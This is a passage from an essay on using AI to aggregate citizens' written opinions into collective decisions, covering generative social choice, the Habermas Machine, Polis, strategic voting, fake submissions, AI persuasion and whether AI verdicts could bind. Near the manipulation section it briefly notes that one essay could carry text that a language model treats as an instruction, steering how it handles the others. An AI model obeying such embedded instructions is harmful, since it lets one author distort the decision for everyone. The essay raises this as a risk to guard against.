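- A generative query gives the model the answers of a whole group and a number r. The model writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, this is the statement that best suits its least satisfied member. If r is 1, the statement may delight one person and nobody else.

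The slate comes from a greedy procedure, meaning one that makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people:

1. The model writes the statement with the highest 20th-best rating.
2. The system adds it to the slate and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until the slate has five statements.

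Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements in the slate. The condition requires a way to match the same number of people to each statement so that no group of at least n/k people has grounds to object. A group has grounds to object if all its members would rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates her own matched statement below that level.

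In an invented example, ten people discuss whether to close a high street to cars and rate statements from 0 to 6. There are two statements, so each should represent five people.

| Statement | Six walkers | Four drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 6 | 0 |
| Keep it open | 0 | 6 |
| Close it at weekends only | 3 | 3 |

The fifth-highest rating is 6 for closing the street, 0 for keeping it open and 3 for weekend closure. The procedure therefore picks "Close the street to cars" and matches five walkers to it. It must match the second statement to the remaining five people, one walker and four drivers. Weekend closure is the only statement that none of them rates 0, so the procedure picks it.

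All four drivers would prefer "Keep it open", but they are one person short of the five needed to object. If one walker became a driver, the same slate would fail the condition, because five people would rate "Keep it open" at 6 and their matched statements lower. The greedy procedure gives the four drivers a better result than the guarantee requires, since the original condition allows a slate of two differently worded statements for closing the street, which would leave all four at 0.

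The procedure depends only on the order of the ratings, so counting the top rating as 100 instead of 6 would not change the result. It compares people's levels but not their gains, in the terms used for Ann, Ben and Cy. It still assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

### What the guarantee requires with 100 million essays

A generative query has to include every group member's opinions, or at least a summary of them. Fish and colleagues prove that this creates a problem of scale. Without assumptions about people's preferences, no procedure can guarantee a representative slate if each generative query covers at most

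(n/k) × (1 − 1/k)

people, however many queries it makes. The limit grows in proportion to n. With 100 million essays and five statements, it is 16 million people. If a summary of each essay took 500 tokens, the model would have to read over 8 billion tokens at once, more than 8,000 times as much as fits into a context window of a million tokens.

Small queries can miss popular statements because narrow ones crowd them out. Suppose 20 million people would be happy with one statement, but every smaller group also has a statement that appeals only to its own members. A model that sees only a smaller group may return the narrow statement every time, so the popular one never appears. Even if each query covered 12.5 million people, a slate of ten statements would require more than 10<sup>360,000</sup> queries in the worst case.

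Real opinions are probably not like that. If people disagree mainly along a few dimensions, such as how religious they are or how much they want the state to spend, a statement that appeals to many different small groups will usually appeal to others too. For this case, Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample of people is enough for each generative query. The required sample is at most a constant times

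k<sup>4</sup> × (d + log(k/δ))

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and d measures how complex preferences are. More exactly, d is the largest number of people for whom every possible subset has a statement that only its members rate above some level. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people rate a statement lower the further it is from their own position, d is 4. With five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people times the constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

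The sample size doesn't depend on n, so a national version is conceivable. But if the constant were 1, the model would read fewer than one essay in a thousand when writing the statements, so it might never see a citizen's unusual idea at that stage. The system would use the rest of the essays only to predict how their authors would rate the statements. For five statements, that would take about 300 million predictions, because the system scores everyone who is still unmatched in each round.

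### The trial on abortion policy

Fish and colleagues tested the system in August 2024 on US opinions about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents online, whose mix of sexes and 2020 voting behaviour matched the country's. The participants answered open questions, summarised their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. Half of them took more than 26 minutes. An earlier version of the paper reported a separate trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

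GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, answered the queries. When it predicted different values for two ratings, it usually put them in the right order, but it was poor at finding people who could agree on a statement. The researchers therefore had it rate every participant on 50 features drawn from the responses, then grouped people with similar profiles using a standard clustering method. The model wrote a statement for each group, and the system kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

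Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents rated all five, and the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one chose a rating below "well".

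Much simpler methods might do nearly as well. The same people rated five statements that GPT-4o had written after reading all the responses in a single prompt. When they were matched to these statements in the same way, 78 of the 100 felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The more elaborate procedure did better on the fairness condition. Its largest group with grounds to object had five members, compared with nine for the simple prompt, and a violation would have required a group of 20. This comparison covers only the statements on the two slates, so it can't prove that either slate met the condition.

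Nobody used the slate to decide anything. It describes disagreement about abortion but doesn't resolve it, since a legislature could not adopt all five statements. For higher-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on both the slate and one another's statements. The slate would be used only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds to object to it.

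### Limiting words instead of statements

In the abortion trial, the researchers had to choose the number of statements beforehand and had no direct control over how long the statements were. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number with a total word limit. If 80 people share 160 words, each person controls two words, and a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. If nine in ten people hold one opinion, statements of that opinion get nine-tenths of the space.

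The procedure starts at the highest rating and looks for a statement that enough people would rate that highly, with longer statements needing more people. When it finds one, it adds the statement and removes as many of those supporters as the statement needed. Otherwise, it accepts a slightly lower rating and tries again.

They also prove how much of the guarantee remains when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings are off by at most one point, and its statements win only 80 percent of the support that the best possible statement would win, a group is sure of representation only if it is 1.25 times the usual size. Even then, the guarantee holds only to within two points of the rating that all the group's members would give some other statement. This is more useful for a real system than a guarantee that assumes a perfect model, but someone still has to measure the model's errors.

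Boehmer and colleagues tested the method, which they call PROSE, on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's average ratings ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. On the reviews of an obesity medicine, two of the simpler methods were not significantly worse, including one in which a model predicted what people would say without being given any of the reviews.

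Only GPT-4o rated these slates. PROSE used the same model with different instructions, so the scores may reflect the model's own errors. Each run took between 9.6 and 25.4 million tokens of input. If input rose in proportion to the number of people, 100 million essays would take at least 12 trillion tokens.

### The Habermas Machine

A slate can give opposing camps separate statements, but a group that has to act together may want a single text. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to produce one. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of rational public discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, who worked in small groups on questions such as Brexit, immigration and universal childcare.

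The process has four steps:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
3. The members rank these four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. The members write criticisms of the chosen statement. The model uses them to draft revised versions, and the members vote again.

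The system uses the Schulze rule, which starts from majority votes between pairs of statements. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as they did for the three tram packages, the rule compares chains of victories by the weakest victory in each.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues found that participants' views moved closer together after the process, but not when people only read one another's opinions. Views also converged when the researchers tried the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly.

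These findings support the idea that a model can draft a text that a small group will accept. They are weaker evidence about millions of essays, because each member of these groups could read four statements and criticise the winner. The groups also didn't have to live with a decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine in detail but adds that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentator accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion.

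### Common ground and the right to veto

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze rule is a poor test of common ground because even a slight majority can override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but no minority was guaranteed that influence.

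In an example from Chooi and colleagues, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, but a slight majority prefers the insulting one, so the Schulze rule picks it. The rule's result doesn't depend on how many copies of an option there are. Tessler and colleagues chose the rule for that property, which would have stopped the paraphrase of budget B from changing the winner in the example with 19 voters. With the 100 statements, the same property means the result doesn't reflect how rare and extreme the insult is among the model's outputs.

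Chooi and colleagues instead use a proportional veto like the one Dong and colleagues give to minorities, but they weight each statement by how often the model would write it. A minority of 10 percent can block a statement if all its members prefer a set of other statements that makes up more than 90 percent of the model's output. It can therefore block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99 percent of statements. Statements that no group can block form the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

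When there are infinitely many possible statements, every one of them may be blocked by some group. The researchers therefore add a small tolerance, ε, to the share of statements that a group must prefer in order to block one. This ε is unrelated to the inequality aversion in Atkinson's formula. A statement's critical ε is the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it, so a value near 0 is good.

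In their procedure, a model writes a batch of statements, and randomly chosen voters take turns removing the remaining statement they like least until only one is left. The number of statements needed depends on the tolerance ε and the acceptable probability of failure, but not on the number of voters. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula in their proof gives about 10,800 statements. No citizen could look through that many to find the worst one, so a model would have to choose for her.

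Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on voters simulated by a language model. For each of six topics, the model wrote one statement for each of 100 people with varied backgrounds, then ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The methods used only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto method reached an average critical ε of 0.0008, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule and 0.0865 for counting only first-place rankings. The order was the same on the other five topics.

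The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement directly. They compared varied voters with a population of conservatives only. These are the average critical ε values for abortion:

| Method | Varied voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model that knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model that also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
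| Model that instead sees descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For varied voters, the model's statements were about as good as those chosen by ordinary voting rules. For conservatives, they were worse than statements chosen at random, even after the model had read 20 of the conservatives' own statements. It had apparently written for the general population instead of for them. This is a serious risk in asking a model to write a consensus from a town's essays, because towns differ from the national average. The experiment tested the rules and the model only on simulated voters, so it doesn't show how real people would respond.

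The model still influences the outcome under the veto method, because what it tends to write determines how many alternatives a group must agree on to block something. If it produced 99 insulting statements for each neutral one, the same minority could not block the insults. Chooi and colleagues accept that someone has to choose a source of statements that voters find broadly acceptable. Blair and Larson's method, which applies a rule at each word, also depends on the model that proposes the words.

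### Polis

Polis, an open-source website that dates from 2014, handles much larger groups by letting participants write the statements themselves. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes how people submit comments of up to 140 characters on a topic the organisers set. Other participants can agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment, then groups people who voted alike. It highlights comments with strong support in every group.

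Ranking comments by agreement across groups differs from counting total support. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. A comment with 90 percent support in the large group and 10 percent in the small one has 82 percent overall. Another has 70 percent in both. A rule based on agreement across groups ranks the second comment higher, although fewer people support it. The small group gains influence because the software has identified it as a group, and it might not identify a scattered minority of the same size.

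Polis uses only votes, not the text of comments, so it doesn't need a language model for this and avoids the problem of comments with similar wording but opposite opinions. However, its results may not form a coherent position. Connor reports that a Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one trial because its members saw no connection between the comments the software had presented as consensus. Connor argues more broadly that such systems create "illusions of consensus". The developers of Polis have experimented with using language models to write summaries, which would make the results easier to read but could also make them look more unified than they are.

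The best-known official use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, when a public consultation process called vTaiwan used it to discuss how the country should regulate the ride service Uber. Participants agreed on points such as proper insurance for passengers. Officials and other interested parties then used the results as an agenda for discussion. The government made the final decision and drew on the points of agreement when it wrote new rules.

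### AI summaries in Kentucky and Japan

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. Almost 8,000 people took part, roughly one resident in twenty. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and voted more than a million times. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used language models to sort the ideas by topic and summarise where people agreed and disagreed. The comments by 41 people in the test of PROSE came from an older discussion in Bowling Green than this one.

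The average participant voted on at least 125 ideas, about 3 percent of the total. Most residents therefore never saw most ideas, which is one reason a summary was useful. Many proposals had very wide support. The results went to local leaders preparing a long-term plan, who had no obligation to adopt any of the proposals. The exercise also left out budget trade-offs, since a resident could agree with a hundred popular ideas without saying which the council should pay for first.

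In Japan, a candidate and then a political party have used AI to consult the public. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and used AI to group opinions voters had posted online. He revised his manifesto during the campaign in response to public suggestions. He lost, with about 150,000 votes. In 2025 he founded the party Team Mirai, which lets visitors discuss its manifesto with a chatbot that can turn their suggestions into proposed edits. Anno won a seat in the upper house that July, and the party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

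Team Mirai has given citizens a way to get their written suggestions into a national legislature. But people at the party decide which suggestions to accept, and its members of parliament cast their own votes. Anyone can send a suggestion, including people who will never vote for the party, and no published rule sets how many suggestions it takes to change a policy.

### How these systems differ from Wolfram's proposal

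Wolfram's aggregator would work out what policy to follow, whereas the systems tested so far mostly return statements or summaries, and people then decide what to do with them. Many of the systems' designers want people to keep making those decisions. Boehmer and colleagues say that PROSE should at most inform decisions, not automate them. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly support using AI to discover what a group might agree on, but regard its use for binding decisions as dangerously misguided.

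Writing a collective text also requires less information than choosing a policy. To build a slate, it's enough to know how well each statement expresses a person's view, but choosing a budget requires knowing how good or bad the budget would be for her and how her loss compares with someone else's gain. A driver might feel perfectly represented by "Keep it open" and still lose very little if the council closed the street. Ratings of statements therefore can't replace the comparisons needed to choose between plans X, Y and Z.

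These systems also take different inputs from a promptocracy. Participants wrote prose, rated statements or voted on comments, and none of the systems ran a citizen's code. If the hospital worker submitted her essay to one of them, a language model would read her scoring formula as text and might miss that the limit on the shelter's budget is absolute. PROSE would then try to fit her opinion into the two or four words she controls. These systems also consult people about one topic at a time, while a promptocracy would apply old essays to new questions.

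Research on closer versions is only beginning. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for building text-processing algorithms into methods of collective decision-making. One possible step is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Boehmer and colleagues show that their theory already covers it, with projects in place of statements and costs in place of word counts. The model would have to invent projects that residents want and estimate what each would cost, which they judged to be beyond GPT-4o. Errors in cost could also be harder to correct than errors in length, because a council might not discover that a model's estimate for a new bridge was wrong until it had started building.

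## Exaggerated, duplicated and machine-written statements

The people who tested slates and the Habermas Machine had little reason to misstate their opinions, because nobody acted on the results. Citizens would have a reason to do so once an aggregator turned their essays into policy. The second premise requires citizens to be both able and willing to state truthfully what they want. Even honest people make errors, as the Wharton students did, but citizens may also misstate their preferences on purpose, submit them several times, or have someone else write them.

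### Exaggeration under a sum of scores

Let Ann and Ben each score two plans from 0 to 10, and let the aggregator add up the scores.

| | Ann's scores (P, Q) | Ben's scores (P, Q) | Totals (P, Q) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 6, 5 | 5, 7 | 11, 12 | Q |
| Ann exaggerates | 10, 0 | 5, 7 | 15, 7 | P |
| Both exaggerate | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 | tie |

Ann's real preference for P is half as strong as Ben's for Q, but the last row doesn't show that. The essays now contain no more information about the two plans than ticks on a ballot would, as also happened when the aggregator rescaled everyone's scores.

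Citizens who answer honestly lose influence to those who exaggerate. If nine people truthfully prefer P by one point each, a tenth who reports 0 for P and 10 for Q outweighs all nine.

With three plans, Ann also has to guess what other people will write. Her honest scores are now 10 for P, 6 for Q and 0 for R.

| Everyone else's totals (P, Q, R) | Ann is honest | Ann gives Q 0 | Ann gives Q 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
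| 50, 55, 52 | Q wins | P wins | Q wins |
| 40, 50, 58 | R wins | R wins | Q wins |

In the first case she should bury Q, and in the second she should promote it. Honesty isn't her best choice in either.

A finer scale doesn't help much. According to *Preference Intensity Representation*, two rules that add up scores are equivalent for strategic voters in large elections if their most extreme ballots are the same apart from scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the most extreme ballots give every option either 0 or 10. These correspond to the ballots in approval voting, where people tick each option they accept, so in theory scoring from 0 to 10 achieves no more than ticking for such voters. *Overstating* reports that voters in small electorates need not exaggerate, but that even there, extra grades don't significantly change which options can win.

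### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rule is safe from false rankings. Arrow's theorem is about ranking all the options, while theirs is about choosing a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives these conditions for a rule that works from people's rankings:

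1. Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Non-dictatorship: there is no person who always gets the option she likes best among those that can win.
3. Range: at least three options can win.
4. Resoluteness: the rule always picks exactly one winner.
5. Strategy-proofness: nobody can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five.

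Scores contain more information than rankings, so this version of the theorem doesn't cover score-based aggregators. But Gibbard also proved a broader result in which people may submit anything, including an essay. It applies to any procedure that involves no chance, allows at least three outcomes and has no dictator. If people may have any preferences, somebody will sometimes have no submission that is best whatever the others submit. Ann was in this position with plans P, Q and R. Even if a richer language let her say more in her essay, she would still have to guess what the others will submit.

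Manipulation disappears in some special cases. If only two plans can win, nobody has a reason to lie in a simple majority vote. Nobody has a reason to lie either when the median is chosen and everyone has an ideal point on a single scale. Suppose three citizens want 4, 6 and 11 trams an hour. The average is 7, and the third citizen can raise it to 20 by asking for 50, but the median stays at 6 whatever larger number she writes.

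Adding chance to the voting rule can also remove the incentive to lie, but the choice of methods is narrow. Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of rules under which only one voter matters and rules under which only two options can win. The aggregator could draw one essay at random and carry it out. Residents would then have no reason to lie in their essays, but the town would get one resident's whole vision, which Chalmers had called unworkable.

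Computational difficulty may not prevent manipulation either. Under some voting rules, finding a successful false ranking is computationally hard in the worst case, but Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple procedure that finds one quickly under others, including the Borda count. Worst cases may also be rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random false ranking by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. Citizens would still need to know roughly what others want, but opinion polls supply much of that information, and an AI that helps to draft essays could work out which false ranking to submit.

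Some strategic voting is fairly harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees as defending voters who back a compromise they really prefer to the likely winner. Ann does this when she gives Q a 10 to keep out R. Her false score would affect only one result in a single election, but in a promptocracy it would stay in her essay, and the AI would use it for later decisions on which she had no such motive.

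### Making influence costly

Economists have designed rules that make exaggeration expensive. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. People state what each plan is worth to them in money, the plan with the largest total wins, and each person pays for the loss that her statement causes everyone else:

payment = (best total the others could have had without her) − (the others' total under the chosen plan)

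We can treat the scores in the two-plan example as dollars. When both people are honest, Q wins. Without Ben, Ann would have had P, worth $6 to her, instead of Q, worth $5, so Ben pays $1. He still benefits, because Q is worth $2 more to him than P. If Ann exaggerates, P wins and Ben loses $2. Ann then has to pay $2 for a plan worth only $1 more to her, so she would have done better to tell the truth.

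This works in general because Ann's report changes her payment only by changing the plan. Her benefit minus her payment equals the plan's total value to everyone, minus an amount she can't affect. So she does best when the aggregator finds the plan with the largest true total, and her honest statement helps it find that plan. The mechanism avoids Gibbard's result by restricting preferences. It assumes that people want to keep their own money and value a dollar equally under every plan.

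It fails when people cooperate. If Ann and a friend each claim that P is worth $100 more to them than Q, P wins, and would still win if either withdrew. Neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything.

Unequal wealth is a more basic objection. Seth Baum points out in a 2024 paper on manipulation that rich people may pay a lot for something they don't care much about. If one resident offers $500 for a better view and another can offer only $50 for a bus to her dialysis, the mechanism would select the view. Defenders can reply that a society should first correct its distribution of income, but a council has to decide about the bus before then.

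Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed, reduces the advantage of wealth. A person who wants v votes on an issue pays v<sup>2</sup>, so someone who spends 100 times as much as her neighbour gets only ten times as many votes. Once she has v votes, one more costs about 2v. If she thinks a vote has a probability p of changing the result, and the change is worth u to her, she stops buying when 2v = pu. If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care.

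That is still ten times as many, so trials often replace money with equal allowances of artificial credits. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives each used 100 tokens this way to prioritize spending bills. Equal credits remove the effect of wealth but create two other distortions. People save credits for close contests, so their votes reflect a guess about p as well as the strength of their preferences. And a citizen with urgent needs on ten issues gets the same number of credits as one who is comfortable whatever the council does.

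### Counting people or arguments

Both payment schemes depend on verifying people's identities. Ten quadratic votes cost 100 credits if cast under one name but only 10 if split across ten names. Ann could also play both parts in the $100 scheme herself. If scores are simply added up, each extra identity adds another full set.

Fake submissions are already a problem in public consultations. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted about 7.7 million of the fake comments under invented names.

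Even genuine submissions measure public opinion poorly. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) studied 70,075 comments on 36 proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The rules drew between 71 and 18,200 comments each. Of all the comments, 59.5 percent expressed opposition and 25.8 percent expressed support. The sample favoured rules that attracted attention, and explicit opposition was 19.2 percentage points lower in a comparison sample of other rules. An aggregator that treated such comments as votes would partly measure which side was more motivated to write.

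An AI could instead consider each distinct argument once, however many people make it. Nina Mendelson, a legal scholar cited in *DOCKET* (2026), objects that agencies should take individual comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference, even though their concerns are more diffuse and harder to engage with. *DOCKET* itself found that comments on US rules were often specific and supported by evidence, contrary to their reputation among scholars.

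In the hospital worker's essay on the town budget, her wish for fewer burglaries should count once, because she is one person. Copying her estimate of what youth work achieves into 10,000 essays would add no evidence for it. But if 10,000 residents sign the same letter asking for late buses, each of them should count. An aggregator that deleted near-identical essays as duplicates would leave out most of these residents, and it would miss false essays that a language model had worded differently.

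### Length, style and place in the pile

A long or eloquent essay shows that its author had time, education or a good language model. None of these makes a late bus more valuable to her, so they shouldn't give her preferences more weight.

Language models don't reliably ignore differences in wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested models that decide on remedies from consumers' complaints about financial companies. The models often made a different decision about money when the same complaint was worded differently. Rewriting the complaints in a standard style reduced some gaps between groups and reversed others, and did not make individual decisions stable.

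Tests of whether AI models favour longer answers give mixed results. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers when quality was similar. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference depends on the model. Three of five models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. These models were judging chatbots' answers, so the size of the effect on political essays is unknown. A town would have to test its own aggregator and retest it whenever it changed the model.

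Summaries can also favour some authors. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 300 opinions on each of ten topics. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well, and the gap was 34 times as large as for opinions picked at random. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), models that summarised a whole European Parliament debate at once tended to neglect people who spoke in the middle of it. Summarising in stages corrected this, but the summaries still represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully. Most models also covered left-of-centre parties more completely.

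Code has an advantage here, because the score the hospital worker's formula gives a budget doesn't depend on how well she writes, whereas a promptocracy relies only on prose.

### Whose words and whose wishes

Wolfram told Mangu-Ward in 2024 that people might soon use a language model to expand, say, five points into a full document for a regulator. The regulator would then use its own model to extract the two things it wants to know. When she asked whether people could simply send the five points, he replied that a layer of ordinary language makes it easier for two very different systems to communicate.

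Having a model expand citizens' points into essays seems more harmful than useful. If a citizen supplies five points and a model writes ten pages, most of the detail comes from the model, and the aggregator may count it as her opinion. Wolfram also observed that a long document used to show that somebody had made an effort, so ten pages about a bus route were some evidence that the author cared about it. Now that a model can write them, length can't replace scores as a measure of how strongly a citizen feels.

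A statement written with help is still the author's own, and many people couldn't take part without help. The danger is that an AI model also supplies the ideas. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that once AI agents made up half of a group, they influenced the concepts in its consensus 1.24 times as much as the words. Groups led by people settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those led by agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Drafting an essay is a different task, but if millions of citizens used the same model, similarities between their essays might reflect the model's tendencies more than the citizens' agreement.

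An AI can also change what a citizen wants before she writes anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something else, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points towards the position they argued for. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

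The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When it had to match human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting opinions, but in a promptocracy, a citizen who writes her essay an hour after such a conversation puts a mostly temporary opinion into a permanent record. Wolfram's 2023 version adds to the risk, because the AI that records her preferences also debates them. However, the participants were paid to hold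 these conversations, and few voters would spend 14 minutes on one without a reason.

### Manipulating what a society wants

Exaggeration is one of several ways to distort an aggregator's estimate of what a society wants. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) sorts the others using Baum's earlier distinction between standing (whose values count), measurement (how those values are identified) and aggregation (how they are combined). A system's designers can include only their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people as politicians do when they gerrymander districts. Outsiders can keep rivals from taking part, in the extreme case by killing them. If a system counted AIs as members of society, someone could outvote everyone else by copying software.

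Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include honest argument and education, so a designer needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. The designer can't get that standard by aggregating people's values, because manipulation may already have changed the aggregate. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples, who would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if colonists had not killed so many of them. An AI that counts only the living gives the colonists' descendants more influence.

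One of Baum's remedies is a hybrid in which the AI mainly pursues a goal such as total well-being and follows people's stated values where doing so would barely set back that goal. This would limit what manipulators could gain. But he accepts that the designers of any ethical framework can bias it, so the hybrid moves some of the risk from citizens' statements to the choice of goal.

Someone could also write text to manipulate the AI that aggregates the essays. A language model may treat part of a document as an instruction, so one essay could affect how the AI handles all the others.

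### Defences and their costs

The aggregator could reduce each essay separately to a record of fixed size before combining the records. Text written to steer the aggregator would then have less effect on the result, and length would matter less, but some of the detail that essays were supposed to preserve would be lost. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* recommends that anyone who standardises style keep the original text for human review and audit the rewriting program.

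Officials could require proof of identity to stop people from using false identities, but this excludes people without documents and links political opinions to names. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" to avoid the second problem. An issuer, such as a government, checks once that someone is a real person. That person can then prove to other services that she holds a credential without revealing who she is, and each service can limit her to one account. But she still has to enrol, perhaps in person, and the credential doesn't prove that she wrote her essay.

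Removing names may not protect the hospital worker, since a neighbour might recognise her from the late shifts and bus route she mentions. A vote buyer or a violent husband could also recognise an essay he had dictated, whereas marked ballots look too similar for him to pick one out easily.

Having citizens write in supervised rooms without AI would make it more likely that the words were their own, but it would disadvantage people who can't travel, write easily or use the official language. A second approval after several months would remove some of the passing effects of persuasion, though busy people might never return to give it.

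Officials could instead ask a random sample of authors whether they wrote their essays and still agree with them. If 5 percent of the essays were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 99 percent of the time. This check would require someone to be able to trace an essay to the person who submitted it.

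## Whether the result would count as a democratic decision

The fifth premise is that the aggregator's decision may bind everyone. To test this premise alone, suppose everyone wrote honestly, the AI read every essay correctly, and the town found a rule it could defend.

If the AI concludes that the town should close its high street to cars, the council could publish that conclusion as a summary of what residents wrote, or treat it as advice to follow or reject after its own debate. The conclusion could also become law without a further vote. A shopkeeper who disagrees could ignore a summary or campaign against advice, but the police would enforce a law against him.

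Most of the disagreement is about binding decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) would keep language models well away from formal decisions. They welcome the models in the informal public sphere, where people talk, follow the news and hold politicians to account, and they accept summaries of public consultations if these are accurate enough. Revel and Pénigaud also reject any binding use.

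The defenders go further and describe AI that votes or makes laws for citizens. Schneier and Collins, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, imagine a device that continually votes in its owner's name, though they see no clear path from present institutions to such a system. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, Collins describes AI representatives that negotiate with one another and write the laws. In a milder version, human legislators sign the bills and can veto bad ones. Under the augmented democracy that Hidalgo presented in a 2018 talk, a citizen could leave her digital twin on autopilot or have it ask her before each vote.

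### The case for a binding result

Defenders can point out that somebody already has to interpret what voters want. Suppose a member of parliament has 70,000 constituents and meets ten of them every week. After a year she has heard from 520, less than 1 percent, yet she votes on behalf of all 70,000 on hundreds of questions that her manifesto never mentioned. An aggregator would at least have read what each of them wrote. Even Lazar and Manuali grant that politicians often represent voters badly, and that AI agents that worked well could be more faithful.

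Collins also makes two arguments about power. The first is that human legislators differ in influence and skill, so some constituents are better represented than others, whereas AI representatives could all have equal bargaining power. The second is that whoever decides what appears on a ballot limits what voters can choose. If AI representatives drafted policy themselves, voters would no longer depend on that person, although the model drafting the options would have some of the same power.

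AI representatives could also act between elections. Countries vote every few years largely because organising a vote is slow and expensive. Collins suggests that citizens might leave the government alone in quiet years and take control during a war or an economic crisis.

He concedes that this makes a strong case only if democracy is a way of adding up preferences to maximize average satisfaction. Most democratic theorists think it is more than that.

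### Reasons for the losers to accept a result

People usually obey laws they voted against. One objection is that an AI's verdict would give them less reason to:

1. A binding decision should give the people who lose a reason to accept it, apart from its content.
2. A majority vote does this, because they had as much control over the result as the winners and can see how it came about.
3. An AI's verdict offers them neither, even if it matches citizens' preferences more closely.
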